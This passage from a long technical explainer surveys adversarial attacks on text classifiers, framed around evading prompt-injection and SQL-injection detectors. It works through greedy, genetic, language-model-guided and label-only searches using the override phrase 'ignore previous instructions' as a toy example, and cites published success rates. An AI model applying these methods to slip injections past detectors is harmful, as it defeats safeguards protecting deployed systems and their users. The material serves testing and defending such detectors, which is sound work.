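| Fake news, character-based convolutional network | 93.4% | 92.7% | 11.0% |

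Testing with random rewrites would have made these models look robust. The size of the gap also varies widely, and accuracy on the original text doesn't predict it. The two fake-news networks differ in accuracy by less than three points on original text and by almost 69 points under attack.

Replacing a word with one that has a similar vector may stop an injection from working, so the same team's experiment on genes is a better parallel. A gene encodes a protein in groups of three letters, and several groups often encode the same building block. Swapping these groups leaves the protein unchanged, much as a grammar-based rewrite leaves an SQL query equivalent. Their recurrent network recognised mouse gene sequences with 94.6% accuracy, which fell to 8.9% after the search made swaps that changed 9–10% of the letters.

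### Plateaus and smoothing

Between the boundary edges there are often large regions where edits hardly change the score. One cause of these plateaus is the logistic function, which flattens out at both ends. If an edit lowers the sum in a logistic detector from 8 to 6, the score falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975, which still rounds to 1.00. A drop of the same size from 1 to −1 lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.27. Redundant cues also make a score flat. Many convolutional networks keep only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the text, so if two phrases set off a filter equally, replacing either one leaves that filter's output unchanged. In a random forest, each tree compares features with fixed cut-offs, so an edit that moves no feature across a cut-off does not change the score.

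Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry matters*, measured how steep a classifier is around individual texts. They object to treating the embedding space as flat, since steps of equal length can have very different effects on the output. Their measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how far the output probabilities move after a small step in the most sensitive direction. For a logistic detector with score s and weights wᵢ, it comes to

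λ = s(1 − s)(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The factor s(1 − s) is largest at a score of 0.5 and nearly zero when the score is close to 0 or 1. With the toy detector's weights, λ is 2.2 at a score of 0.475, 0.94 at 0.88 and 0.003 at 0.9997.

On film reviews, Datta and colleagues found that texts with a large λ were fragile. Replacing a single word with a synonym, or changing a name, could reverse the verdict, and in some cases accuracy on such texts fell to 20%. Edits to texts with a small λ rarely changed the verdict, even when they should have. A convolutional network still wrongly called one review negative after "worst" had become "best" and "poorly" had become "brilliantly". An injection detector can be similarly insensitive to changes in an attack that it misses with full confidence. These results are the closest available evidence that vulnerability clusters, but they compare separate reviews and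 don't show the shape of the region of misses around any one review.

Regularisation, which adds a penalty for large or uneven weights during training, makes the score change more gradually. If the toy detector spreads its total weight of 5.0 evenly, each word has a weight of 1.67. The original command still scores 0.88, but replacing any one word now leaves the score at 0.61, so the attacker needs two replacements instead of one. The boundary grows from five edges to six, but all of them are now at least one edit away from the original.

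Pierazzi and colleagues tested this idea on DREBIN, a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps, and on Sec-SVM, a variant with more even weights, which force an attacker to change more features. They evaded both by transplanting code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Producing an evasive app took a few minutes on average, though the attack took longer against Sec-SVM.

Kuleshov and colleagues smoothed their gene classifier differently. During training, they shifted the embeddings in the direction that most increased the classifier's error and trained it to give the right answer anyway. This raised accuracy under a fresh attack from 8.9% to 33.9% and left ordinary accuracy unchanged at about 95%. However, removing plateaus also helps an attacker with score-based access, because each query on a gentle slope gives a small hint about which edit to try next, and queries on a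 plateau give none.

### Can a few errors be close to everything?

On an idealised graph, any classifier that makes a few errors has one near almost every input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, proved this for strings of n bits, where an edit flips one bit and every string is equally likely. The graph is the Boolean cube, which for n = 3 is the ordinary cube of the toy example. Let μ be the share of strings that the classifier gets wrong, at most one half, and let μ′ be any larger share from one half up to but not including 1. Then at least a share μ′ of all strings lie within

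r = √(n·ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n·ln(1/(1 − μ′))/2)

flips of an error. For n = 1000, μ = 1% and μ′ = 99%, each square root is about 48. So if errors cover 1% of the inputs, 99% of the inputs lie within about 96 flips of one.

The proof uses the fact that, among sets of a given size, a ball (all strings within some distance of a centre) grows least when every string within r flips of it is added. The defender therefore does best by packing all the errors into a ball, for instance around the string of 1,000 zeros. With this arrangement, the errors are the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, about 463 or fewer. A random string has 500 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, and 99% of all strings have at most about 537, so changing 74 ones to zeros brings any of them into the ball. Diochnos and colleagues get the same 74 by direct calculation, and find that 37 flips are enough for half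 of the strings. The formula gives a higher figure, 96, because it has to hold for every n.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every space with concentration of measure, which means that nearly all the probability lies close to any set that contains at least half of it. One example is a string of n positions, each filled independently from its own distribution over any alphabet. An attacker then needs to change only on the order of √n positions to cause an error. Earlier proofs had shown only that such errors exist, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) showed that an efficient algorithm can find them for these strings.

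None of this transfers directly to detectors. The words of a text depend heavily on one another, and nearly all random strings are gibberish that no application will ever receive. At eight bits per character, 1,000 bits are only 125 characters, and 96 flips could alter most of them, though the share of bits that need flipping falls with length, from 30% at n = 100 to 3% at n = 10,000. Flipping bits can also change what a text does, so an altered attack may no longer work. And "error" in the theorem covers false alarms as well as misses, so the nearest error to an attack might be a harmless text that the detector blocks.

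The theorem fits better if the graph contains only versions of one payload. If the payload has n places with two equivalent forms each, and all combinations work, the versions form a Boolean cube. Every node is a working attack, so every error is a miss. With 200 such places and a miss rate of 0.1%, half of the versions are within about 26 edits of one the detector misses, while two random versions differ in 100 places on average. With 12 places, the bound is between six and seven edits, which is useless because two random versions differ in only six on average. The argument therefore applies better to long, flexible prompts than to short SQL payloads, provided that the places are independent.

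Researchers have checked the assumptions mainly on images. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched real image collections for sets that cover a given share of the images and grow as little as possible when all images within reach of an attack are added. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a set covering 5.94% of the images grew only to 18.13%, so the data would allow a classifier with those error rates before and after an attack. A leading robustly trained model had an error rate of 12.70% before the same attack and 52.96% after it. A set of roughly that initial size grew to 29.21%, so concentration can account for little more than half of the model's errors under attack. Concentration explains much more on handwritten digits, where the estimated error under attack was 8.28% and the measured error was 10.70%.

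### Rival explanations

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) argues that geometry does not make adversarial examples inevitable for natural images, because people recognise pictures quite robustly and so robust classifiers must be possible. If they were inevitable, no amount of training would remove them. The paper proves that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the data of at least one class fits into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. One does exist if every class is compact in this way and the classes are far enough apart. Injections are probably compact enough, since they are a minute fraction of all strings. It is doubtful that they are far enough from harmless text, since deleting "never" from "never ignore previous instructions" turns harmless advice into an attack.

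Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated those volumes for three image collections. The volumes shrank so quickly as resolution increased that a well-known inevitability bound gave a probability below zero, which made it uninformative. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution. For one model, the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total squared change rose about fourfold. The team leaves open whether the cause is the design of neural networks or the combination of geometry and data.

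A different explanation is that training sets are too small for the vocabulary. Kuleshov and colleagues consider words that are equally common in both classes but, by chance, appear more often in one class of the training data. If a word makes up a share p of the text and each class has N words of training text, the logarithm of the ratio between its two observed frequencies is roughly normal, with mean 0 and variance (2/N)(1/p − 1). If there are 50,000 such words with p = 1/100,000, and N = 2 million, about 700 of them will appear at least twice as often in the benign class by chance, and an attacker can insert them or substitute them for synonyms. With ten times as much training text, there would be almost none. Naive Bayes will learn these chance differences because its weights are these ratios, but Kuleshov and colleagues have to assume that neural networks learn them too.

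Theoretical results differ on how much more data would help. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in some problems robustness requires more data than ordinary accuracy does. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a few examples contain enough information to find a robust classifier if one exists. The two results, both reported in a 2018 paper by Mahloujifar and colleagues, are compatible because the examples can contain enough information even if we have no algorithm that can use it.

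Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that the vulnerable features are real patterns, not accidents: they do predict the label, but a small change can destroy them. This claim is more general than saying that models learn the shortcuts of particular datasets. Their main evidence, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarise it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, came from training a model on images that an attack had pushed towards a wrong class, with that class as the label. The model classified ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained something useful about the class, even though the labels looked wrong to a person.

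Gorton and Lewis prefer an explanation based on how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. These effects are normally small, but an attacker can combine many of them. If 30 features each add 0.05 to the feature that determines the verdict, it moves by 1.5. In small networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and training against attacks reduced both. In an image classifier, they found indirect signs that robust versions had less superposition, but they could not change superposition there to test its effect. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly links superposition to vulnerability.

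The experiments on text count against the simplest versions of two of these accounts, though they do not settle the matter. If chance correlations or brittle patterns in the data were the whole cause, models trained on the same data should share them, and an attack on one should work on the others. Kuleshov and colleagues found only moderate transfer on Yelp reviews. When reviews were altered to fool one model, the other models still classified 78–91% of them correctly, compared with 88–95% of the original reviews. A general shortage of data is also an unlikely cause, because the Yelp collection has almost 600,000 reviews, though rare words are still rare in it. A more direct test would be to train one encoder design at several widths on the same injections. If superposition is the cause, the wider versions should be harder to fool, but there is no reason to expect that if the cause is a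 shortage of data.

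## How do gradient-free attacks use the score to choose what to change?

An attacker with score-based access can get past a detector without knowing why it is vulnerable. Each score shows whether an edit brought the text closer to the threshold, and that is enough to guide a search. Nearly all published searches repeat the same loop:

1. Propose changes to the current text.
2. Discard versions that violate a constraint, for instance because the payload would stop working.
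3. Send the remaining versions to the detector and record their scores.
4. Keep the version or versions with the lowest scores, and stop once one falls below the threshold.

*TextAttack* (2020) describes a toolkit for building attacks from interchangeable parts. A transformation generates changes, constraints filter them, a goal function defines success, and a search method selects what to query and keep. To test a SQL injection detector, a tester could keep the search method and replace the synonym list with rewrites that the SQL grammar guarantees are equivalent. Checking constraints doesn't use up the query budget, since the attacker can do it on their own database or language model.

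### Ranking words and replacing them in order

Suppose a text has 40 words with 50 possible replacements each, and the attacker wants to change five of them. There are 658,008 ways to choose the five words and 50⁵ ways to replace them, which makes about 2 × 10¹⁴ versions. At a hundred queries a second, trying them all would take about 65,000 years. A greedy attack needs at most 290 queries. It first deletes each word in turn to see how far the score falls, which takes 40 queries. It then works through the five words that caused the largest falls, starting with the largest. For each one, it tries all 50 replacements and keeps the one with the lowest score, which takes another 250 queries in total.

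In the toy detector with three words, the original command scores 0.88. The score falls to 0.45 without "ignore", 0.57 without "instructions" and 0.71 without "previous". The attacker therefore replaces "ignore" first, and the rare synonym used earlier is enough to get the command past the detector. Deleting "ignore" also brings the score below the threshold, but the remaining text is no longer an attack, so the deletion is useful only for measuring how much the word affects the score.

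These measurements require a precise score. When the score is near 1, a deletion lowers it too little to show in two decimals. With four decimals, the attacker can see the drop and recover the approximate sums using the formula ln(s/(1 − s)).

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, an attack that queries the classifier only to rank words by importance. It tests four ways of measuring importance. One replaces the word with a placeholder for unknown words and measures how the score changes. Another compares the scores of the text up to the word with and without that word. A third makes the same comparison for the text from the word onwards, and the fourth combines the second and third. The attack then puts typos into the top-ranked words without checking their effect, up to a limit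 of 30 character edits. On spam emails averaging 190 words, typos in the words chosen by the best ranking reduced a recurrent network's accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%, while typos in random words reduced it only to 67.8%. A character-based network still had 75.4% accuracy after the best of the four rankings. The recurrent network's accuracy fell further because it replaced almost every misspelled word with the same placeholder.

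Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, also used the score to choose replacements. Their attack, TextFooler, ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the score, and skips function words such as "the" and "when". For each remaining word, it looks up to 50 neighbours in a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech or that, according to a separate sentence encoder, change the meaning of the text too much. It then tests the remaining candidates on the target model. If any of them reverses the verdict, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

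TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a BERT news-topic classifier from 94.2% to 12.5%, using an average of 357 queries per item. The items averaged 43 words, and the attack changed about 22% of the words, or nine or ten per item. Deleting each word once to score it took 43 queries, which left about 33 for each changed word. This is fewer than the 50 candidates per word because the filters discard many of them before the attack queries the model. The number of queries rises roughly in proportion to length, and fake-news articles averaging 885 words took an average of 4,403 queries.

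*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its replacement words from a language model. BERT learns in pretraining to fill in masked words, so it can suggest words that suit the context. The attack ranks words by masking each one instead of deleting it. It then runs BERT once over the original text and takes the most likely words at every position. The original word stays visible during this run because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well suggest "dog". BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. Attacks on prompt-injection detectors would need a similar check, since replacing "ignore" with "obey" reverses the command.

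The team compared three attacks on fine-tuned BERT models, whose accuracy on the original texts was between 94% and 98%:

| Texts | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items, 43 words | 10.6% accuracy, 213 queries | 12.5%, 357 | 51%, 3,495 |
| Yelp reviews, 157 words | 5.1%, 273 | 6.6%, 743 | 31.0%, 6,137 |
| Fake news, 885 words | 15.5%, 1,558 | 19.3%, 4,403 | 58.3%, 28,508 |

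This doesn't show which search method is best, because the attacks also choose from different sets of replacement words. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that such attacks differ in their candidate words and constraints as well as in the order in which they replace words.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, isolated the effect of the search by running different searches with the same candidates and constraints. Jin and colleagues had found ranking essential. When TextFooler chose words at random and changed the same share of them, the news model kept 80.8% accuracy instead of 12.5%. Yoo and colleagues instead let the attack continue until it had tried every word. On Yelp reviews with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, random order then succeeded 53.9% of the time and deletion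 ranking 54.3%. Random order also needed only 118 queries on average, against 238, because it skipped the deletions. But on reviews whose classification every search had reversed, it changed 11.2% of the words instead of 9.4%. With replacements from HowNet, another lexical database, ranking did raise the success rate, from 72.3% to 91.9%. The most consistent benefit of ranking is therefore fewer edits, which matters for injections because every additional edit could break the payload.

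With white-box access, the attacker can estimate the effect of every swap at once. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) represented each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with b moves the 1, and the estimated change in the classifier's error is the gradient at b minus the gradient at a. One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to rank all 20,700 possible swaps in a 300-character text with a 70-character alphabet. HotFlip considers only swaps that give real text, so it avoids moved vectors that match no word. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small step and a swap is a large one, so the attacker still has to run the classifier on the changed text to learn its true score. With a beam search, which keeps several promising versions at once, HotFlip fooled a news classifier on more than 90%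 of items, even when success required at least 90% confidence in a wrong topic. But gradients don't necessarily identify the best words to attack. Yoo and colleagues found that in 12 of 15 settings, ranking words by the effect of deleting them or replacing them with an unknown-word placeholder worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient.

### When two changes work only together

A greedy search evaluates each change by its immediate effect. Suppose a command contains two phrases, and the detector's sum is 2.0, for a score of 0.88. Rewriting either phrase alone raises the sum to 2.4 and the score to 0.92, perhaps because the mixture of styles was common among attacks in the training data. Rewriting both lowers the sum to −0.6 and the score to 0.35. A search that accepts only changes that lower the score will reject each rewrite on its own and never reach the combination. Deletion ranking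 can also miss two redundant cues, because deleting only one of them leaves the score unchanged, so both rank at the bottom of the list.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, identified a condition under which greedy search is guaranteed to do fairly well. Applied to a detector, let g(S) be the most that an attacker can lower the sum by changing only words in the set S. The condition is that returns diminish. For any sets X and Y with X contained in Y, and any word w outside Y,

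g(X ∪ {w}) − g(X) ≥ g(Y ∪ {w}) − g(Y).

A function is called submodular if changing w helps at least as much after a few other changes as it does after those same changes plus others. For such a function, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best reduction possible with the same number of changes. The pair of phrases violates this condition because the option of rewriting B adds nothing to g on its own but adds 2.6 once A is in the set.

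The guarantee doesn't ensure that greedy search will find a successful set of changes, even when one exists. If the best five changes would lower the sum by 2.5, greedy search is guaranteed to lower it by only 1.58, and the toy command needs a reduction of more than 2.0. Lei and colleagues proved the property for a simplified convolutional network and for a recurrent network whose running state is a single number, so their proof doesn't cover the encoders in most current injection detectors. They also proved that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method can always find it.

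The guarantee also requires the search to re-evaluate every remaining word after each change, whereas TextFooler ranks the words only once. In the 40-word example, this takes 2,000 queries for the first change and 9,500 for all five. A beam search of width eight, which continues from the eight best versions instead of one, could need 62,000 queries. But it can keep a rewrite that looks slightly worse at first, as long as fewer than eight others look better. Searches for SQL rewrites can also store unfinished versions in a tree or a priority queue and return to them later.

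*PivotAttack* (2026) makes a similar criticism of attacks that rank words independently. It argues that combined effects matter most for long texts and robust language models, where a single change is often not enough to reverse the verdict. Its attack looks for groups of words that together keep the verdict from changing, and it needs only the predicted label.

### Combining partial solutions

A genetic search maintains a whole population of rewrites. In Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, the population has 60 members and evolves for at most 20 generations. The attack works as follows:

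1. Mutation creates the first generation. For each member, the attack picks a random word in the original text, finds up to eight close neighbours in a set of word vectors, and uses a language model to keep the four that fit the context best. It queries the target with each of the four and inserts the one with the best result, even if that is worse than the original word.
2. Selection favours the members closest to success. Their fitness is the probability that the target gives to the label the attacker wants, which for a detector would be 1 minus the score. The fittest member passes unchanged into the next generation, and the others become parents with a probability proportional to their fitness.
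3. Crossover builds a child from two parents by taking each word from one or the other at random. The child then undergoes a mutation of its own.

This can find the pair of phrases that greedy search misses. A member in which only A is rewritten has a fitness of 0.08, while one with a change that has no effect has a fitness of 0.12, so the first is still about 70% as likely as the second to become a parent. If it is paired with a member in which only B is rewritten, each child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both rewrites. However, this method needs many more queries than greedy search. Testing four candidates for each of 60 members takes 240 queries in the first generation and almost as many in each later one, for a total of about 5,000 if the search runs to the end.

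Alzantot and colleagues reported a success rate of 97% on film reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy baseline. But the baseline also picked its words at random, so the gap exaggerates the advantage of a population. These are some of the results that Yoo and colleagues got for BERT with WordNet synonyms. The query numbers are averages for successful attacks:

| Search | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews |
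|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.4% success, 24 queries | 53.9%, 118 |
| Deletion ranking | 54.0%, 40 | 54.3%, 238 |
| Greedy with re-evaluation | 59.4%, 69 | 63.2%, 1,480 |
| Beam of width eight | 65.8%, 303 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
| Genetic | 65.6%, 1,063 | 62.1%, 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4%, 2,078 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

Particle swarm is another population method, in which each member also borrows words from its own best earlier version and from the best version in the population. Across 15 settings, genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. Greedy search with re-evaluation came close to beam search's success rate with a fraction of the queries. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on such models may be approximately submodular, which would mean that an attack's success seldom depends on changes that work only in combination.

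The source of replacement words affected success more than the search method did. On Yelp reviews, deletion ranking succeeded 33.7% of the time with word-vector neighbours, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet. By analogy, how easily an injection can evade a detector may depend mostly on how many ways its payload can be changed and still work. The success rates come from topic and sentiment classifiers of 2020 or earlier, so they are mainly of historical interest, but the search methods apply to any detector that returns a score.

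### Language models that propose the rewrites

Swapping single words limits the attacker to versions with the same sentence structure. It can also take several thousand queries per text, and an operator would probably block a client long before it sent that many. Newer attacks reduce the number of queries by having a large language model propose better rewrites.

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, allowed 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites let users post between 10 and 100 times a day. On a news article, deletion ranking would use up all 50 before making the first replacement. Their attack, TREPAT, splits the text into fragments and has a language model rephrase each one. A rephrasing usually changes more than it needs to, so TREPAT compares it with the original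 and splits the differences into separate changes. In one example, the model replaced "rise of" with "surge in", "is resulting in" with "has caused" and "discontent" with "unease". These three changes can be combined in seven ways, and a beam search of width five looks for a combination that reverses the classifier's decision. On a measure that combines success with similarity to the original, TREPAT did better than word-replacement attacks under the query limit, especially on long articles. For an injection, separating the changes would also let the attacker leave out any that damage the payload.

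Other recent attacks use smaller language models to suggest single words, and they need more queries. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) found that a wider beam succeeds more often but takes more queries and produces less coherent text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacks models that score texts, for example to rank search results. At each step, its search makes 16 variants of every version in the beam and keeps the best 16 overall, for up to 512 steps. With a full beam, that is 256 queries per step and up to about 131,000 in total. Only someone who runs the target model themselves, such as a developer testing a detector, could realistically make that many queries.

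Language models can also direct the search. The Dynamic Deceptor attack in *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to explain the target's verdict, a second to turn the explanation into instructions, a third to rewrite the text, and a fourth to rate how similar the rewrite is to the original. If an attempt fails, the attack returns the result to the models and tries again, for up to eight rounds. The Static Deceptor needs less computation and uses a single model for the analysis and rewriting. Both attacks receive only the target's label, not a score, so they rely on the language model's understanding of the text to choose what to change.

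The targets were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which classified texts according to a prompt. When GPT-4o was both attacker and target, the Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 51.5% of the spam text messages that GPT-4o had classified correctly, and the Static Deceptor on 25.3%. Across all tasks, the dynamic version cost an average of $0.070 per text and the static version $0.015, so the static version was probably cheaper per success. On hateful or offensive posts, their success rates were 96.8% and 92.0%. PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model makes fixed kinds of edits such as typos and synonyms, did not exceed 1.2% on any of the five datasets. Against Llama-3-70B, the Static Deceptor succeeded on 74.0% of spam messages and the dynamic version on 63.5%. But many of the static version's rewrites contained only fragments of the original message, and Llama still rated them as similar,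 so a high similarity rating doesn't establish that a payload still works.

A language model that receives the score doesn't necessarily use it well. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 and human volunteers to fool an encoder that distinguishes true accounts from invented ones with 78% accuracy. Both had up to ten attempts per text and saw the encoder's verdict and confidence after each one. Llama made 90.6% of the invented accounts pass as true, but only 4.2% of the true accounts pass as invented. The human success rates were 52.7% and 52.2%, respectively. Llama reached its best result on invented accounts after an average of 2.4 attempts.

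An attacker that followed the score well should have managed more than 4.2% in the harder direction. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama makes generic changes that the encoder associates with truth, whereas people deliberately use cues of deception. Much of Llama's success may therefore come from its usual writing style rather than from the feedback. Against an injection detector, that style would help if the detector associates it with harmless text and hurt if it associates it with attacks. Comparing first attempts with later ones, or hiding the score from some attackers, would show how much the feedback contributes.

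Another way to use fewer queries is to train the attacker in advance. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) does this by reinforcement learning on models that take little compute and run offline, and it counts only the queries sent to the real target for each text. This is reasonable if the target's operator never sees the training queries, but it makes the figure hard to compare with TextFooler's 357, which includes every query used to learn about the model. Przybyła and colleagues describe XARELLO, a related method that learns from repeated attacks on the target itself. They note that this may not work if the operator updates the target frequently.

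## What can an attacker learn from a yes-or-no answer alone?

With label-only access, an attacker can't tell whether an edit helped unless it reverses the verdict. In the toy detector with three words, replacing "previous" with a rare synonym lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.73. A score-based search would count this as progress, but a label-only attacker sees "blocked" both times. *TextDecepter* (2020) points out that operators can easily hide scores, which makes the important words hard to locate. Deleting "ignore" would still reveal its importance, because the toy detector passes the remaining text. But if a text scores far above the threshold or contains redundant cues, no single deletion changes the verdict, so every word looks equally unimportant.

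A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. If the detector catches 99.9% of the versions an attacker might submit, the attacker can predict almost every answer, so a query yields about 0.011 bits on average. Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues note in *A Machine Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls* (2018) that sophisticated search algorithms have no advantage over random attempts when most changes make no visible difference.

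### Binary search between two texts

Verdicts are more informative when the attacker already has a text on each side of the decision boundary. Suppose that 64 single edits lead from a blocked text to a passed one. The attacker submits the version after 32 edits. If the detector blocks it, the verdict must change somewhere in the second half of the path, and if the detector passes it, somewhere in the first half. Five more queries narrow the remaining 32 edits to 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. The attacker now has two texts that are one edit apart and get different verdicts, after six queries instead of the 63 it could take to check the versions in order.

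The text in this pair that passes the detector is useful to the attacker only if its payload still works. If the path leads from an attack to an ordinary email, the edits may destroy the command long before the verdict changes. Even if every edit keeps the payload working, the search may not find the smallest set of edits that gets the text past the detector. Suppose the attacker replaces "previous", "instructions" and "ignore" in that order. The toy detector passes the text after the second replacement, although replacing "ignore" alone would have been enough. A neural detector's verdict may also change several times along the path, and binary search finds only one of these changes.

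Some queries may also harm the attacker more than others, for instance if a firewall locks out clients that it has blocked repeatedly. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), which concerns attacks on image classifiers, reports that standard binary search makes many of the more harmful queries. In the example with 64 edits, binary search gets three "blocked" answers on average if the verdict is equally likely to change at any point. An attacker who starts at the text that passed and undoes one edit at a time gets at most one "blocked" answer, but may need 63 queries.

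### Guarantees for linear filters

Lowd and Meek use the term "sign witness" for a pair of inputs that differ in one feature and get different verdicts, because in a linear filter the pair shows whether that feature's weight is positive or negative. They assume that the attacker has an ideal message, that any change makes it less useful to the attacker, and that the attacker wants the most useful message that passes.

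Lowd and Meek proved that if the features are continuous numbers, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε above zero, with polynomially many queries. The attacker first uses a sign witness and binary search to find a point almost on the boundary, then moves the feature that differs in the witness one unit further into the passing region, so that the distance to the boundary is known. Next, the attacker measures how far each of the other features must move to reverse the verdict. A feature that has to move by 0.2 has three times the weight of one that has to move by 0.6. The attacker then returns to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because this lowers the sum at the least cost.

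Whether a word is present is a Boolean feature, and for these the guarantee is the weaker one mentioned earlier, a factor of two, which holds only if every change costs the same. The algorithm starts from a message that passes and repeats two steps:

1. Undo any change that the message doesn't need in order to pass.
2. Replace any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes.

Suppose an attacker on the toy detector starts with a message in which "previous" and "instructions" are replaced, which scores 0.35. Step 1 can't undo either change, because restoring "previous" raises the score to 0.60 and restoring "instructions" raises it to 0.73, both too high to pass. But step 2 can swap both changes for a replacement of "ignore", which gives 0.475. The factor of two follows from the same kind of swap. If some passing message had fewer than half as many changes, at least one of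 its changes would lower the score more than two of the current ones together, and the algorithm would have found that swap.

The attacker does this without learning the whole filter. Lowd and Meek also proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether a given Boolean feature can ever affect the verdict, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

They tested the algorithm on the two spam filters trained on Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common words to add or remove, the median run took 10,000 queries against the maximum-entropy filter and 25,000 against naive Bayes. With 23,000 words, the medians rose to 119,000 and 261,000 queries. More than half of the messages the algorithm found needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible, and none needed over 50% more. These figures leave out 27.6% of the runs against maximum entropy and 16.3% of those against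 naive Bayes, because the attacker never found a sign witness and couldn't begin.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the results to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The attack still takes only polynomially many queries. We have no reason to expect either class to be convex for a deep detector. The exchange argument also requires each change to contribute the same amount whatever else the attacker has changed, but in a deep network a word's effect depends on its context. A sign witness found in one text may therefore mislead the attacker in another.

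Lowd and Meek give an extreme example of what can go wrong without such structure. A filter passes exactly two inputs, and the attacker knows only the less useful one. Every other query returns "blocked" until the attacker guesses the more useful one, and 100 Boolean features allow about 10³⁰ combinations. The theorems also assume that the attacker can submit any combination of features, which Lowd and Meek acknowledge is an idealisation. Someone rewriting an injection can submit only real texts and must keep the payload working. The guarantees therefore don't carry over to deep detectors, but that doesn't make those detectors safe.

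### Starting from a text that passes

Most label-only attacks on neural text classifiers keep the idea of starting on the passing side. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, describe an attack with three stages:

1. Replace words at random positions with random synonyms until the verdict changes, up to 30% of the words.
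2. Put the original words back one at a time, beginning with those that bring the text closest to the original in meaning, and stop before the verdict changes back.
3. Run a genetic search, with a population of 30, for a combination of synonyms that is closer still to the original.

The genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues measured fitness by the target's score. This search instead measures it by similarity to the original text, which the attacker can compute without the target, and uses the verdict only to decide which candidates to discard. Similarity guides the search back towards the original, but it can't guide a search from the blocked side towards the boundary. On film reviews averaging 215 words, the rewrites that fooled BERT differed from the original in 20.1% of the words after the first stage, 6.0% after the second and 3.1% after the third.

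An attacker who starts with many changes can also find combinations that a greedy search misses, such as the earlier pair of phrases that lowers the score only if they rewrite both. A random start may rewrite both phrases, and the second stage will then keep both rewrites, since restoring either original phrase gets the text blocked.

Later attacks mainly make it more efficient to bring the changed text back toward the original. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) chooses which word to restore next after each restoration, because every restored word changes how much restoring the others would help. It then looks for closer synonyms for the words that remain changed. With a limit of 1,000 queries against a convolutional network that sorts news by topic, it reduced the share of changed words from 43.5% in the random starting texts to 8.8% in the final ones. It was also tested against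 two commercial services on 100 film reviews, with up to 350 queries per text, and changed an average of 7.1% of the words for Google Cloud and 6.2% for Alibaba Cloud.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, set much smaller budgets. Their attack counts how often a change at each position occurs in texts that reverse the verdict, which partly makes up for the missing score. It uses these counts, together with similarity and fluency, to decide which random changes are worth a query. These are results against BERT on film-review sentences averaging 20 words, with 50 queries each:

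| Attack | Access | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | score-based | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| TextBugger | score-based | 32.6% | 10.2% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | label-only | 90.7% | 31.0% |
| HQA-Attack | label-only | 90.7% | 25.2% |
| LBA | label-only | 90.7% | 14.0% |

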